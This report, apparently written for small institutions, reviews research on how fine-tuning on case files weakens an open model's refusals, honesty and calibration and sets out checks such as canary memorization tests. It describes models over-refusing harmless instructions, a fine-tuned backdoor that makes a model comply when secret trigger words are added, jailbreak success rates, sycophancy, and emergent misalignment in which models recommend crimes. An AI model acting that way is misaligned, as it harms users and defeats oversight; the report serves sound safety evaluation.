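Researchers added words that tend to trigger refusals to ordinary instructions, kept the original harmless answers, and trained Llama 3.1 8B on these pairs. With four such words scattered through each instruction, the model refused 91% of the instructions before training. After training, 69% of its answers to a separate set of harmful requests contained no refusal. When the same words came in a block at the end, the model refused 94% of the instructions before training, but only 5% of its answers to the harmful requests contained no refusal after training.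 The model could learn to ignore the ending without changing its other refusals. With a single scattered word, it refused only 33% of the instructions before training, and 11% of its answers to the harmful requests contained no refusal afterward.

So the spread seems to require a model that initially refuses much of its training data and has no simple cue for telling those examples apart from harmful requests. A second experiment held the answers constant and varied only how 100 harmless requests were worded. The more often the starting model had refused a version, the more harmful the trained model became:

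| Harmless requests refused before training | Average harm rating after training (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| 6% | 1.07 |
| 18% | 1.62 |
| 49% | 1.72 |
| 88% | 2.03 |

Training on the original wording gave a rating of 1.00. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences may be due to chance.

Some real case files could have the same effect, although this is an inference because none of these studies trained on them. A legal-aid office might want a summary of a client's statement about how he diluted and sold heroin. A school might want a chronology of a child's account of sexual abuse. If the starting model declines some of these tasks and the training answers show the finished summary, training works against refusal much as it did in the experiment. The alarming details can occur anywhere in a file, so checking only one part of it could miss them.

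The effect may be smaller for two reasons. An office usually puts the same instruction before every record, such as "Summarise this statement for the duty solicitor", and the model may learn to comply only after that instruction. Current chat models may also refuse few of these tasks before fine-tuning. The office can check this by running the starting model on its training prompts and counting the refusals. If there are almost none, this particular mechanism is unlikely to matter.

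Adding ordinary records to risky training data may not offset its effect on refusal. In a fixed set of 1,000 examples, most of the increase in harmful answers appeared only when more than 70% of the examples were risky. But when Wang and colleagues kept all 1,000 risky examples and added up to 2,000 dialogue summaries or maths problems, in all but one of the mixtures at least 79% of answers to harmful requests still lacked a refusal. The average harm rating fell, so some of those answers may have been less harmful.

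### Models trained on medical data

*SafeTune* (2026) describes a clinical assistant similar to one a hospital might build. Its developers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on 8,000 doctor-patient consultations. The model's score on medical exam questions stayed the same, but the share of harmful requests it refused fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. It began to answer questions such as how to make illegal substances.

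*RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) trained an adapter for Llama 3.1 8B on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The model then complied with 33% to 38% of the requests in three collections of harmful prompts. The paper doesn't give the model's rate before this training, but the same starting model complied with 7% in another of its runs. Exam questions are very different from patient records, so these figures can't predict the effect of training on a hospital's own files.

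The evidence from published medical models is more mixed. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) compared 14 of them with their general-purpose counterparts. Each model controlled a simulated hospital robot and received 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm or displaying a patient's records on the room's television. GPT-5.4 judged whether each response broke the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics.

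| Medical model | Violations compared with the general-purpose counterpart |
|---|---|
| Meditron3, OpenBioLLM, Aloe | More |
| UltraMedical | Fewer |
| MedGemma, 4 billion weights | More |
| MedGemma, 27 billion weights | Fewer |

Across all the pairs, seven medical models had lower violation rates than their counterparts. The medical models' rate was 3.4 percentage points lower on average, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.451). This doesn't show that medical training is harmless, because the developers used different methods and some may have added safety training. Many of the medical models were also built on Llama, and the Llama models in the study averaged a violation rate of 80.7%, which left little room for it to rise. But UltraMedical's results do suggest that medical training need not weaken refusal.

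The comparison also shows that an institution choosing an open-weight model usually gives up some safety before it trains anything. The median violation rate was 72.8% for open-weight models and 23.7% for closed commercial ones, though newer and larger open-weight models did better. Nakao and Takemoto point out that hospitals that run a model locally for privacy reasons are choosing from the less safe group.

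Evidence from outside medicine is thin. Chhabra and colleagues tested public versions of Llama 2 that others had fine-tuned for medicine, law and finance. None complied with any of 100 general harmful requests. But on harmful requests from their own fields, the medical model complied with 28.8%, the legal model with 17.0% and the financial model with 8.5%. The starting model's rates on these specialised requests are missing, so fine-tuning may not have caused the failures. Even so, a legal-aid office's model could refuse every harmful request in a standard test and still comply with harmful legal requests.

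### Why the office may not notice

Staff may not notice that refusal has weakened, because they judge a model by the task they trained it for, and its performance on that task may well improve. The Yale models diagnosed patients more accurately after fine-tuning, and the clinical assistant in *SafeTune* kept its medical score while refusing far fewer harmful requests. Measuring the loss on held-back records won't reveal the problem either.

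Staff may not notice that refusal has weakened, because they don't normally send harmful requests and the model's behaviour on ordinary ones may hardly change. Wang and colleagues trained a model on reworded requests that greatly increased its harmful answers, but its refusal rate on 200 ordinary instructions only went from 3.0% to 3.5%. Any change that staff do notice may look like an improvement. For example, a nurse who asks what dose of paracetamol is dangerous will probably be pleased that the assistant no longer refuses to answer.

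Qi and colleagues imagined a school that fine-tunes a chatbot for its pupils, trusts the starting model's safeguards, and doesn't realise that fine-tuning has weakened them. To find out, the school would have to send the model harmful requests before and after training, as the minimum checks later in this report require. Such a test can still miss deliberate tampering. The team trained a version of GPT-3.5 that complied with 4.2% of the test requests as written, but with 63.3% when three secret words were added to the end.

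### Staff tools and public chatbots

How much a lost refusal matters depends on who can send prompts and what the model can do. If only social workers can use an assistant, and it only drafts letters, then weaker refusal of questions like how to build a bomb adds little risk. Social workers are unlikely to ask, and anyone who wanted to know could use one of the many models with no safeguards.

Harmful requests that look like normal work are a bigger concern. A housing officer could ask for reasons to turn down an applicant because of the applicant's birthplace, or a receptionist could ask for an ex-partner's address. Nakao and Takemoto found that most model families were more likely to go along with plausible-sounding orders, such as delaying an emergency response, than with theft or open destruction. An institution should rely on access controls to protect records, but a refusal might make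 a staff member reconsider a discriminatory letter, which access controls would not stop.

Weaker refusal may also make a model more likely to follow instructions hidden in a letter from outside the institution, but this is an inference, because these experiments tested direct requests.

A public chatbot's users may include children, people in crisis and strangers who try to get past its safeguards for fun. If a school's chatbot explains to a pupil how to hide self-harm, the school has in effect given that advice and may be liable for it. If a public chatbot clearly refuses fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning, that is a good reason not to launch it until someone has repaired and retested it. The institution can also add a filter such as Meta's Llama Guard, which checks questions and answers for harmful content. The filter is a separate model, so fine-tuning the chatbot does not alter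 it. However, the filter may also block legitimate conversations about abuse or drugs.

A staff tool can turn into a public one without any further training. The school may later open its teachers' assistant to pupils, or someone may expose the server to the internet by accident. The model needs a new safety test before any planned change of audience.

### Repairs and what they cost

The simplest fix is to add safety examples to the training data, each pairing a harmful request with a refusal. Qi and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5 and Alpaca. Adding 250 examples cut harmful compliance from 31.8% to 21.8%. Adding 500 cut it to 19.7%, but adding 1,000 cut it only to 22.1%. All three rates are well above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning. The researchers did not measure whether the added examples made the model less useful.

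Guo and colleagues had better results when they added safety examples afterwards. Ten were enough to reverse the damage from 100 ordinary examples, and 50 reversed the damage from 5,000. In the versions of Llama with adapters, the changes in scores on three general tests ranged from −0.1 to +2.0 points. One fully trained version lost 10.6 points on a test of yes-or-no questions. These scores come from versions that had received extra safety training before the damage, so an ordinary downloaded model may be harder to repair.

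General exams also don't show whether a repaired model has become too cautious. A legal-aid assistant could do well on science questions and still refuse every file that mentions heroin. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* describes a safety test that can detect this problem. It combines 420 harmful requests with 350 harmless ones, 250 of them from XSTest, a collection designed to detect exaggerated caution.

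RefusalGuard tries to prevent the damage during training. It first identifies the directions in the model's internal numbers that are associated with refusal, then trains small edits to those numbers instead of a standard adapter. The training program minimises

L = L_task + λ · average ‖P(h′ − h)‖²

Here L_task is the ordinary loss, h is the list of numbers at a chosen layer, and h′ is the edited list. P keeps only the part of the edit that lies along the refusal directions, so the program penalises only changes to refusal. A larger λ makes the penalty stronger.

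In the MedQA experiment, this reduced harmful compliance from between 33% and 38% to between 4% and 5.2%, while accuracy on the medical questions was 77.5% instead of 79.2%. However, Asif and Amiri report both that the protected model refused about 95% of the harmful requests and that 24% to 27% of its answers received the highest or nearly the highest harm rating, compared with 39% to 43% for the standard adapter. The refusal rate and the harm ratings can hardly both be right, so the improvement may be much smaller than the main figures suggest if the ratings are reliable.

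SPECTRA, the method that Chhabra and colleagues propose, repairs a finished model without further training. It compares the starting model's internal numbers for harmful and harmless prompts, and takes the difference between the two averages as the refusal direction, r. It then changes some of the fine-tuned model's weights so that the output h of those weights becomes

h′ = h + β · r, where β = α · rᵀΠh

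The constant α sets the overall strength. Π keeps only the part of h that is typical of harmful prompts, so a harmful request should get a strong push towards refusal and an ordinary request almost none.

| Fine-tuned model | Harmful requests from its own field: before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medicine | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| Llama 2, law | 17.0% | 6.5% |
| Llama 2, finance | 8.5% | 7.1% |
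| Gemma 2, medicine | 20.0% | 5.4% |
| Gemma 2, finance | 71.8% | 7.0% |

After the repair, scores on tests in the models' own fields fell by at most about 2 points. The financial version of Gemma 2 had the largest drop on a general test, 5 points, and the largest rise in false refusals, 1.3 percentage points. However, the team measured false refusals on 1,000 everyday instructions, and a repaired model might be more cautious about files that describe violence or abuse. The repair also protected unevenly against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's refusals. One automated jailbreak method still worked 43% of the time on the legal model, down from 66%.

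SPECTRA takes little computing power, but an office without machine-learning staff would struggle to use it because each model needed its own settings, and someone has to choose the layer and adjust the strength. The tests covered only Llama 2 and Gemma 2, which are both now old models.

Other quick repairs can make a model refuse more harmless requests. SafeMerge, which blends some of the fine-tuned model's layers with safer weights, took less than five seconds to raise the clinical assistant's refusal rate from 57.5% to 72.0%, and *SafeTune* reports almost no change in clinical accuracy. But when Chhabra and colleagues applied SafeMerge to their five models, false refusals rose by 11 to 19 percentage points.

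Even a reminder in the prompt can make a model refuse harmless instructions. When Nakao and Takemoto told 17 of the least safe models to act responsibly, the average violation rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%, while the smaller MedGemma model's refusals of harmless instructions rose from 7.0% to 96.3%. A badly adjusted change to the weights can do even more harm. One attempt to repair the clinical assistant in *SafeTune* left it refusing only 13.5% of harmful requests, far fewer than before the repair, and cut its clinical score to 20.7%.

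## What fine-tuning does to honesty

A model is honest if its answers match what its information supports, which includes indicating when it lacks the information to answer. A fine-tuned model may get facts wrong that it used to get right, or invent an answer where it would once have indicated that it had none. Some models trained on deliberately bad advice have also recommended crimes in reply to unrelated questions. These problems have different causes, so evidence of one doesn't show that a model has the others.

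### New facts can damage old ones

Case files consist mostly of facts that were not in the starting model's training data. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) showed why that can be a problem. The researchers trained a version of Google's PaLM 2 on short factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation.

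The researchers first tested which answers the model already knew. They put each question to it in ten prompts with different worked examples and collected 17 answers per prompt, consisting of the most likely answer and 16 random samples. A fact counted as unknown if none of the 170 answers was correct, and as highly known if the most likely answer was correct in all ten prompts.

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its score on held-back questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes over the data. When the team stopped training there, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and including them had done almost no harm. Longer training lowered accuracy. After 50 passes over unknown facts alone, the model correctly answered only 55.8% of a separate set of questions that it had answered reliably before fine-tuning, compared with 95.6% when training stopped early.

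Gekhman and colleagues summarised the pattern in a formula for accuracy, in per cent:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3·K − 8.3·U

K is the number of known facts the model has learned to answer in training, divided by the size of the training set, and U is the same ratio for unknown facts. Learning an unknown fact therefore does about as much harm as learning a known one does good. The harm also spread to kinds of questions not in the training data.

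Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026). They trained each model on 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, then tested it on other facts it had known before the training. The table gives results for the Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. The larger models showed the same pattern.

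| What the team trained | New facts learned | Old facts still correct |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, on known and new facts | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| All weights, on known facts only | – | 95.8% |
| Feed-forward layers only, on known and new facts | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only, on known and new facts | 1.0% | 93.1% |

Using an adapter did not solve the problem, as the model still got only 78% to 84% of the old facts right, whatever the adapter's rank. Training only the attention layers worked much better, because the model learned the question format without learning the new facts. That could suit an office that wants the model to learn its house style but keeps its facts in a retrieval system. It would not fully protect privacy, since Savine could still detect training records through adapters on attention layers.

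The damage was smaller when the training data was more ordinary. After training on 15,000 general instructions from Alpaca, the same Qwen model's accuracy on a set of known facts fell from 82.0% to 79.5%. When the team trained only the attention layers, accuracy rose to 86.0%.

The new facts seem to interfere with similar facts the model already holds. When Kaplan and colleagues taught a model about invented places with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", it began to make mistakes about real cities. When they used random codes as names, it forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. Case files are full of ordinary surnames and street names, so they are probably closer to the realistic names that caused mistakes. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) adds that even a small amount of data can make a model invent facts markedly more often if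 everything it learns about one type of knowledge is new, as might well be the case with a council's tenancy records.

In these experiments, models answered short questions from memory. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) cites studies that found the same problem in longer text. But an office usually puts the letter or case file in the prompt, so the model can take the facts from there and has less need to store them. The risk should then be lower, as long as the prompt contains every fact in the training answer.

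### When every question in the archive has an answer

An archived enquiry often doesn't contain all the information the reply was based on. Suppose a benefits office fine-tunes a model on 3,000 old enquiries and the replies its officers sent. One tenant had asked whether she would lose any help with her rent if her adult son moved back in. The answer depended on his income, which she hadn't mentioned, so the officer phoned her, then wrote to say that her payment would fall by £18 a week. The archive contains her enquiry and the reply, but no record of the call.

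This example trains the model to state a figure that nothing in the prompt supports. Before fine-tuning, the model might have asked for the son's income. If every reply in the archive gives a decision, training makes that question less likely and a confident decision more likely. The office could reduce the problem by adding the call notes to the prompt, or by including letters in the training data in which officers asked for missing information.

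Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *SEAT*, measured how far this habit of always answering can spread. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on questions and answers about facts the models could not have known, drawn from two collections of invented facts, PISTOL and TOFU, and news from the first half of 2025. They then asked questions that the models had no way of answering, and human judges decided whether each response properly acknowledged this.

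| Training data | Llama, all weights | Llama, adapter | Qwen, all weights | Qwen, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PISTOL | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4.7% |
| TOFU | 0% | 12.7% | 0% | 15.2% |
| 2025 news | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5.8% |

Before training, the team checked that both models could decline such questions, but it doesn't report what percentage they declined. In one example, it asked Llama whose death Kevin Farrell had announced on 21 April 2025. The correct answer was Pope Francis, but Llama's training data ended before that date. Llama originally replied that it had no information about this, but after adapter training on unrelated invented facts, it named Ringo Starr.

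The training was unusually thorough, since by the end the models reproduced nearly all the training answers perfectly. If an office stops training earlier, its model may lose less of its ability to answer "I don't know" when it lacks the information, but the near-zero scores are still a strong reason to check for that ability after fine-tuning.

A model's ability to recognize questions it can't answer seems to survive fine-tuning. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on general questions and found that it became much less likely to admit ignorance. They then trained a simple classifier on the starting model's internal numbers to tell answerable from unanswerable questions. The classifier still worked well on the fine-tuned model, so the information was still there but no longer determined the answer. Only 60 updates on suitable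 examples restored much of the lost honesty. Guo and colleagues found something similar for refusal.

### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

One remedy is to add training examples in which the right response is "I don't know". Gekhman and colleagues took a training set in which half the facts were unknown to the model and replaced the answers about those facts with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Without the change, it had answered every question and got 43.0% right. As a share of all questions, correct answers fell from 43% to about 36%, but wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%. A benefits office should prefer this result if an officer can deal with the unanswered questions.

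The same remedy can also make a model decline almost everything. When Shi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on medical exam questions, it declined unanswerable questions 21 to 48 percentage points more often than answerable ones across five tests. When they mixed "I don't know" examples into the medical training, the gap shrank to between 3 and 13 points, meaning the model had become worse at telling the two kinds of question apart.

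Yet its F1 score for detecting unanswerable questions rose on four of the five tests, to between 0.67 and 0.70. A model that declines every question would score 0.67 on a test where half the questions are unanswerable, because its precision would be 0.5 and its recall 1. For a test to be useful, evaluators therefore have to include questions that the model should answer and count how many of them it declines.

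*DeclineCraft* (2026) found a similar trade-off in models that others had fine-tuned to abstain when retrieved documents don't contain the answer. In one model with 7 billion weights, this training raised correct abstentions from 57.0% to 89.7%. But the model then attempted only 42.7% of the answerable questions, and its overall accuracy on them fell from 57.9% to 24.5%.

SEAT, the method that Shen and colleagues propose, tries to prevent the loss during fine-tuning. It freezes a random 80% of the weights. It also makes a copy of each training example in which an invented name replaces the real one, and adds a second term to the ordinary loss:

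L = L_task + γ · KL(p₀ ‖ p)

The second term measures how far the new model's predictions p differ from the starting model's predictions p₀ on the copies with invented names, and γ sets how much this difference counts. When the model learns something about Mrs Petrosyan, this term makes it less likely to invent similar details about a stranger. With SEAT, the models responded that they did not know the answer to at least 95% of the unanswerable questions and still recalled about 99% of the facts they should have known. The method needs only the office's own training data, but an office without machine-learning staff would probably have to pay someone to set it up.

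The choice of starting model matters too. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that training models to reason through problems can make them more accurate but less likely to decline to answer when they should. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) studied a related failing, giving in to the user, in 13 versions of open models at different stages of their publishers' training. Models with no chat training rarely abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, but every version with later training sometimes did. The study did not cover further training on an institution's records, which could make models more or less likely to give in.

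### Confidence scores after fine-tuning

An office can also have software calculate a confidence score for each draft and send the doubtful ones to a person. This works only if the scores are well calibrated, meaning that answers with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. A common measure sorts the answers into bands by confidence and calculates the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

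Here n_b is the number of answers in band b, and n is the total. If a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and only 70 are right, the error is 0.2.

Fine-tuning can improve or worsen calibration. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested 12 kinds of confidence score on six models and three tasks, checking whether answers with higher scores were better. Of the 216 combinations, 112 got worse after fine-tuning (43 by a statistically significant amount) and 104 got better (47 by a statistically significant amount). Nothing about the model before fine-tuning predicted whether a score would get better or worse.

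After fine-tuning, confidence scores based on token probabilities tended to become too high, while those based on agreement between several outputs tended to become too low. In one example, before fine-tuning, the model correctly answered that lightning can strike the same place twice, with a confidence of 0.39. After fine-tuning, it gave the wrong answer with a confidence of 0.70. An office that has a person check every draft scoring below 0.5 would have checked the correct answer but not the wrong one.

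Removing unknown facts from the training data could make calibration worse, even though it might seem a sensible precaution after Gekhman's results. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, trained Llama 3 8B on multiple-choice questions whose answers it already knew. Accuracy stopped improving after about 200 updates, but confidence kept rising, until it averaged more than 85% even for wrong answers. When they trained it on unknown answers, confidence and accuracy rose together. Removing a quarter of the known examples improved calibration on one dataset and worsened it on another, so an office can't count on fixing the problem by choosing different records.

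Publishers' training often leaves a chat model overconfident. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that instruction training raised accuracy by 3.7% but also raised calibration error by 13.1%. According to *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), fine-tuning on knowledge from a particular field can reduce this overconfidence.

*Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that training GPT-4.1 mini to state its confidence improved its calibration, including on medical and legal questions from outside the training data, while its accuracy hardly changed. But that training was designed to improve confidence statements. Fine-tuning a model to write benefit letters is not, so any improvement in its calibration would be accidental.

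### Bad advice that spreads to other subjects

Training on bad answers in one field can make a model give harmful answers in others. Researchers call this emergent misalignment and first saw it in GPT-4o after training it on insecure computer code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, found the same effect with wrong advice about health, law, personal finance and other subjects. For each subject, the researchers had a model write 6,000 questions with deliberately incorrect answers. After training on bad car-maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for ways to make money quickly.

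Training on correct advice did not have this effect. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones, which is worrying because a person checking the data is less likely to notice subtle errors.

The OpenAI study traced much of the effect to a pattern in the model's internal numbers that is also active when the model reads quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this pattern made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it in the misaligned fine-tuned models made them safer. A plausible explanation is that imitating such a character makes all the bad answers in the training data more likely at once, so training strengthens the imitation, which then affects the model's answers on other subjects.

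Open-weight models small enough for an office to run can be affected too. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested models with 1 to 14 billion weights, and all became misaligned. The team trained an adapter for OLMo 3 7B in a single pass over 5,900 examples of wrong career advice. About 45% of the model's answers to 44 test questions, many of them unrelated to careers, were then misaligned. Such answers were very rare before training. Training on 5% of the examples, or 295, had about the same effect, but training on 1% did not.

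All 295 examples were wrong, so that result doesn't show that a 5% error rate is enough. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues tested 6,000-example mixtures of good and bad data. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, but insecure code had to make up 75% of the data. They warn that smaller shares might still do harm, since the internal pattern was already stronger at 5%.

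Ordinary test questions can miss misalignment when most of the training data is good. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a version of GPT-4o trained on recipes, 20% of them poisonous. It gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but up to 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the questions mentioned the sea or fishing. An office testing its model should therefore include questions that resemble its own records.

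The effect is fairly easy to reverse. After further training on 120 examples of secure code, the OpenAI team's insecure-code model gave misaligned answers only 0.1% of the time.

### Mistakes in real records

The datasets behind these results were deliberately incorrect, whereas real files are mostly correct, with some mistyped dates, outdated addresses and the occasional bad decision.

The closest evidence is in an appendix to the OpenAI study, which tested the effect of mistakes that people had made naturally. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 samples of vulnerable code from real projects, 5,039 poor answers to maths questions, and 1,876 flawed questions and answers on other subjects. Some of the models gave misaligned answers, but they also produced a lot of garbled text. Among models that remained coherent, fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned. Training on good human-written data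 led to similar problems, and the internal pattern linked to emergent misalignment was not very active. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues do not rule out a real effect from human errors, but the results are reassuring for an office whose records contain ordinary mistakes.

Errors may still make the model worse at its job. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on health, legal and financial answers, of which between 10% and 90% were correct. Performance was poor when only 10% were correct and recovered substantially once at least half were. The paper contradicts itself about smaller amounts of bad data. Its results section calls the effect of 10% to 25% wrong answers insignificant, but its conclusion calls the drop in performance dramatic, so an office can't use the paper to decide what error rate is acceptable.

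A mistake that officers repeat is probably more dangerous than the same number of unrelated mistakes. If a benefits office used the wrong savings limit for two years, its archive would contain hundreds of letters with the same error, and the model would probably learn the wrong limit as a rule. It would then give wrong answers confidently and politely, with no sign of malice. Staff who checked those answers against old letters would mark them as correct.

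None of these experiments fine-tuned a model on a small institution's own case files and measured its honesty before and after. The calibration study included runs with only 100 to 2,000 examples, which is a realistic size, but it used translation, maths and reading questions. Shi and colleagues used medical exam questions, and their main results compare repairs without giving the starting model's scores, so they don't show how much honesty the medical training removed. For an office fine-tuning on a few thousand letters, there is a well-supported risk that the model will answer "I don't know" less often when it should, but the size of that risk is unknown. Refusal tests don't measure this risk, because a model may decline to explain how to make a weapon and still invent a tenant's entitlement. Accuracy scores don't measure it either. Fine-tuning improved the Yale models' diagnoses, but every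 record they were scored on had a diagnosis, so the results don't show what a model will do when a record contains too little to support one.

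## A minimum set of checks for an office with no machine-learning staff

Suppose a legal-aid office has 4,000 closed case files, each containing a caseworker's notes and the advice letter sent to the client. The office wants software that turns notes into a draft letter, and a trustee suggests fine-tuning a chat model with 8 billion weights on the archive. Nobody on the staff has trained a model. I invented the office and its results to show what each check involves and how to read the numbers.

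### Whether to fine-tune at all

The office should first test whether the downloaded model can do the job without fine-tuning. A caseworker writes an instruction, adds three invented cases with good letters, and uses retrieval to supply current benefit rates and housing rules. Two colleagues then rate the model's drafts for 50 recent cases by how much rewriting each would need. If most need only light editing, the office can use the model as it is, without putting any client's details into its weights.

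The *Development Worksheet* from the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre, lists a lack of machine-learning expertise as one reason for a team not to build its own model. Fine-tuning is easier than building a model from scratch, but the worksheet notes that it also requires data for training and testing.

If the drafts are accurate but sound wrong, staff can write a few hundred invented cases in the house style and fine-tune on those. That keeps clients' records out of the weights, although staff still need to test the model's behaviour. The office should train on real files only if both attempts fail. The rest of the example assumes that both failed, and that the office has completed its data protection impact assessment and has a legal basis for training.

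### Preparing the files

The office leaves out any file that some of the assistant's users aren't allowed to read, because the weights can't enforce that restriction. It also removes duplicates. Software finds exact copies easily, but the same letter may exist as a draft, a final version and a scan, and one client may have come back nine times. The office keeps one version of each letter and at most three files per client, which leaves 3,600 files.

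It then sets aside 400 files that the model will never train on. It has to pick these by household, because a client's benefits appeal is not really unseen if her eviction case is in the training data. Of the 400, 100 are for choosing the best version of the model, 200 for the leakage test, and 100 for testing answers and drafts. The other 3,200 files are the training set.

A detection program replaces names, dates, addresses and other identifying details in all 3,600 files. Two staff members then read 100 of the processed files, including both notes and letters, and write down everything the program missed. They should look for names and for descriptions that would identify someone to local people. If the program repeatedly misses the same kind of detail, such as case numbers, the contractor adds a rule for it and the staff members read another 100 files.

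### The model, the training run and a way back

The office downloads the starting model from its original publisher in the safetensors format and verifies the checksum. It rejects any model that can't run without code bundled with it. It also keeps an untouched copy of the model for every comparison.

A contractor does the training, and the office puts the main settings in the contract: an adapter, no more than three passes over the data, and a loss calculated on the letters only. The contractor saves a version after each pass and keeps the one with the lowest loss on the 100 files set aside for this. Someone at the office should ask to see which text the program scores in one example. They can check it without technical training, because the scored text should begin with "Dear" and contain none of the notes.

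The finished adapter needs the same protection as the case files. The office lists every copy, including backups, and the contractor deletes any copies it holds. Users need a login. To check whether the server is open to the internet, a staff member can turn off the wifi on a phone and try the assistant's address over mobile data. If a page loads, the server is open. The server could still be exposed in some other way even if nothing loads, so an IT contractor should also check the firewall. The office also decides who can read the logs and when it will delete them.

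Before launch, the office needs a way to withdraw the model. It keeps the starting model and its written instruction installed, and one named person can switch back to them without asking anyone. That person tests the switch once before anything goes wrong. The office also keeps a list of the files used for each version so that it can respond if a client asks it to erase their data. CHAI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026), a set of slides for small US health centres from the Coalition for Health AI, also recommends deciding in advance what would make the organisation retire a tool.

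### Planting invented secrets

A canary test measures memorization using secrets the tester made up. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) introduced the standard way to score the test.

The office might use the sentence "Her sister [first name] [surname] lives in [town]", with ten options for each blank. That makes 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 possible sentences. It draws one at random and puts it in the letter of an invented client. After training, a program calculates how probable the model finds each of the 1,000 sentences and ranks them from most to least likely. The score, called exposure, is

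exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank)

If the planted sentence ranks first, its exposure is log₂(1,000) − log₂(1), or about 10 bits. If it ranks 500th, the exposure is 1 bit. Each extra bit halves the number of guesses an attacker would need. The maximum exposure depends on the number of candidates, so it is about 10 bits with 1,000 sentences and about 13 bits with 10,000.

The random draw is essential because a caseworker choosing the sister's name might pick one to which the model already assigns a high probability. A randomly drawn sentence that the model never trained on is equally likely to land at any rank, so about half of such sentences score below 1 bit and about 3% reach 5 bits by luck. If the office plants ten canaries, the chance that two or more reach 5 bits by luck is under 4%.

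Measuring exposure, which is how highly a model ranks a planted secret among possible alternatives, can reveal memorization that an ordinary conversation would miss. In one experiment by Carlini and colleagues, a planted nine-digit number ranked first among a billion candidates. The model's most likely answer would have started with a different digit, but a patient attacker could still find such a number.

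Carlini and colleagues found that the wording of a canary made little difference. But in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, an OpenAI study, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) found that it matters a great deal whether the prompt already contains the secret. They fine-tuned a model with about 20 billion weights to sort bank customers' enquiries, scoring only the answers. Each canary was an invented customer whose four-digit reference appeared in the answer. In some runs the enquiry also contained the reference, and in others the team blanked it out. They then tested whether the model could recall the reference when it was hidden.

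| Reference in the training prompt | Times each canary appeared | Median exposure (maximum 13.29) |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | 64 | Below 1.2 |
| Blanked out | 16 | 13.29 |

The model learned to copy the reference when the prompt contained it, which made memorization largely unnecessary. Without the reference in the prompt, memorization was the only way for the model to produce the right answer.

If a program that removes identifying details deletes a client's name from the notes but misses it in the letter, the model has to learn a name that is no longer in its prompt. Partial masking could therefore make the model more likely to memorize the missed names, although the OpenAI experiments used codes and did not test this with real records. The staff who read the processed files should look especially for details that remain only in the letter.

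The legal-aid office plants 20 canaries. Ten have the sister's details in both the notes and the letter, and ten have them only in the letter, as happens when a caseworker learns something by phone and never writes it down. Each canary appears once, like most clients. None of the first ten scores above 4 bits, but six of the letter-only canaries score above 5. The office should add the missing call notes to its training prompts or remove those letters, then train again.

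A good result is harder to interpret. When Schwarzschild and colleagues moved the same kind of canary from the first fifth of training to the last, its median exposure rose from 3.68 to 13.29. With a learning rate that shrank during training, the same move lowered it from 8.76 to 1.32. Adding other canaries that were repeated more often raised the exposure of canaries that appeared four times from 3.36 to the maximum. The office should therefore scatter its canaries at random through the data, and should not treat the score as a measure of the risk to any particular client. The OpenAI team warns that low exposure is not a general guarantee and recommends using other protections alongside the test, including programs that remove personal data, such as OpenAI's own Privacy Filter.

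Carlini and colleagues train a separate test model that contains the canaries. A small office is probably better off leaving the canaries in the model it will use, because runs with the same settings differed widely in the Munich experiments. The invented clients only need names that no real client has.

### Completing real letters

In the true-prefix test, the contractor gives the model the first 40 words of a letter from the office's own files and has it continue, choosing the most likely token at each step. A continuation counts as a match if it repeats at least 20 words in a row from the real letter. The contractor should supply the opening as the start of the model's own answer, because putting it in a user message may produce fewer matches.

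To tell memorized text from stock phrases, the office runs the same test on 200 training files and the 200 held-back files, using both the starting model and the fine-tuned one.

| Model | Matches in 200 training files | Matches in 200 held-back files |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3 | 2 |
| Fine-tuned model | 21 | 8 |

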